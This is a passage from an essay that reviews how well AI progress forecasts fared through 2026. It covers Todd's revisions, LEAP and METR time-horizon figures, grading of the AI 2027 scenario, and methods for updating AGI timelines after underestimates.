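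Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated progress. First, AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he underestimated gains at low benchmark scores. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents about as much progress as one from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and says his forecasts improved.

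In his October 2026 review, Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it by less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed that by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

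LEAP's spring 2026 forecasts of the time horizon show how a group can underestimate a trend it knows about. The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that the longest horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public for the end of the year were all between 3 and 3.5 hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' median of 3.4 hours implies a doubling time of about seven months. If the 80 percent horizon had kept doubling every 131 days, METR's rate for the 50 percent horizon since 2023, it would have reached 5.8 hours by December, close to the six hours Todd had forecast.

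The worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. LEAP's experts also expected progress to be far too slow. According to Murphy and colleagues, the experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would substantially assist in solving such a problem by 2040. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the result. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

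### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project grades its scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If a measure took ten months to make the progress predicted for six and a half, its pace is 65 percent. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace for the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 at about 65 percent. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified rose much more slowly than predicted, reaching 74.5 percent by mid-2025 instead of 85. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion.

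Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, which gave an overall figure of between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The time horizon was growing at 104 percent of the pace predicted by a central run of the scenario's model, or 66 percent of the pace shown by the curve in the original graph, which contained an error.

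In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the rise may come from dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, when SWE-Bench scores were far behind the forecast. By then the scenario also had two clear misses. It predicted that by mid-2026 China's government would bring the country's AI companies together and prioritize computing power, but there was little sign of either. It also predicted that the public would pay much more attention to AI. The group calls this its biggest error but suspects it chose a poor measure, since the survey it picked showed no rise at all. That may be true, but naming a measure in advance is much less useful if forecasters replace it after a miss. Public attention has little effect on how fast AI improves, so this miss matters less for the scenario's dates than for its political predictions.

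Some later evidence showed progress ahead of the scenario's schedule. Todd notes that the scenario predicted annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. AI's effect on the speed of AI research was behind the scenario's pace in February, but Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead in November. However, none of these grades tests the scenario's central claim that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027.

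### What the record can show about AGI

A good record on benchmarks is evidence for a forecaster's AGI date only if people with other dates would have made different predictions. In terms of odds:

new odds of early AGI = old odds × P(result if AGI is early) / P(result if AGI is late)

If both sides expected the result equally, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. This was roughly the case in the survey of 421 people. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the others, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, though those who expected HLMI later did very slightly better.

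A forecaster can also be right about benchmarks and still predict a late date for AGI. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagreed mainly about how much a high score shows. If Erdil is right that benchmarks leave out most of what makes work hard to automate, perfect forecasts of every benchmark would leave the date of AGI almost as uncertain as before. Revenue measures usefulness more directly, and even people who expected fast progress underestimated how fast it would grow. But high revenue doesn't show that AI can do whole jobs, because customers can pay a great deal for a tool that does part of one.

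The choice of questions causes a similar problem. Tournament organisers need questions that a published number will settle, so they ask about test scores, prices and revenue. They can't ask how much a model improves over six months in one job if nobody measures it. A forecaster's hit rate also depends on how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report counts 33 of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Safer predictions could have raised that score, and the counts don't show whether the misses were too early or too late.

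Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have been about right so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. This only weakly supports forecasts of slow adoption, because many people who expect AGI soon made the same prediction. If someone who expected AGI early had thought small effects by 2026 were 90 percent likely, and someone who expected it late had thought them 98 percent likely, seeing small effects would lower the odds of the early date by only about 8 percent (0.90/0.98 ≈ 0.92).

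The forecasts for 2030 may better show which forecasters are accurate. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, co-written by Tetlock (2026), reports the views of economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year, slightly above the usual official forecasts. If AI transforms the economy by 2030, the median forecasts of all five groups will have been wrong. The 2022 tournament's question about Bostrom also resolves that year, and will more directly test the superforecasters' 1 percent against the AI experts' 9 percent.

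### How far to move after being too slow

Forecasters who underestimated the pace of AI progress can correct their forecasts in more than one way, and the resulting dates differ by years. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2025 expected AGI in 20 years, and AI then made three years' worth of the expected progress in 18 months, leaving 17 years' worth.

| Correction | New date |
|---|---|
| Count the extra progress but keep the old rate | mid-2043 |
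| Assume the faster rate continues | early 2035 |
| Assume the rate keeps rising | before 2035 |

The first correction assumes AI will return to a rate that has just proved too low, so it is hard to defend unless the fast period was a fluke. Many people may still do something close to it. Of the LEAP participants who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, 15 percent raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by more than one level on a ten-level scale, and 11 percent lowered it by more than one level.

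One reason to forecast faster progress than the trend is that repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias. Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier again next year should do so now, because they already have the reason for the change. But several misses can have a single cause, as those on the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament probably did, and a forecaster who has corrected for that cause doesn't need to correct for it again. Todd's errors came largely from expecting a return to the slower trend, so the remedy is to use the faster one. Continuing the trend was also hard to beat in the tournament.

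Going further needs separate evidence that progress is speeding up, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic. After about 1973, few researchers still discussed human-level AI as a decade or two away, which was a much larger change than adding a few years to Simon's date. They too had evidence beyond missed deadlines, because they had seen methods that worked in simple demonstrations fail on larger problems.

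Past revisions to a forecast are a poor guide to the next one. Kokotajlo moved his forecast to later dates in December 2025 and to earlier ones in April 2026, so anyone who expected further delays after the December change would have been wrong about the direction of his next revision.
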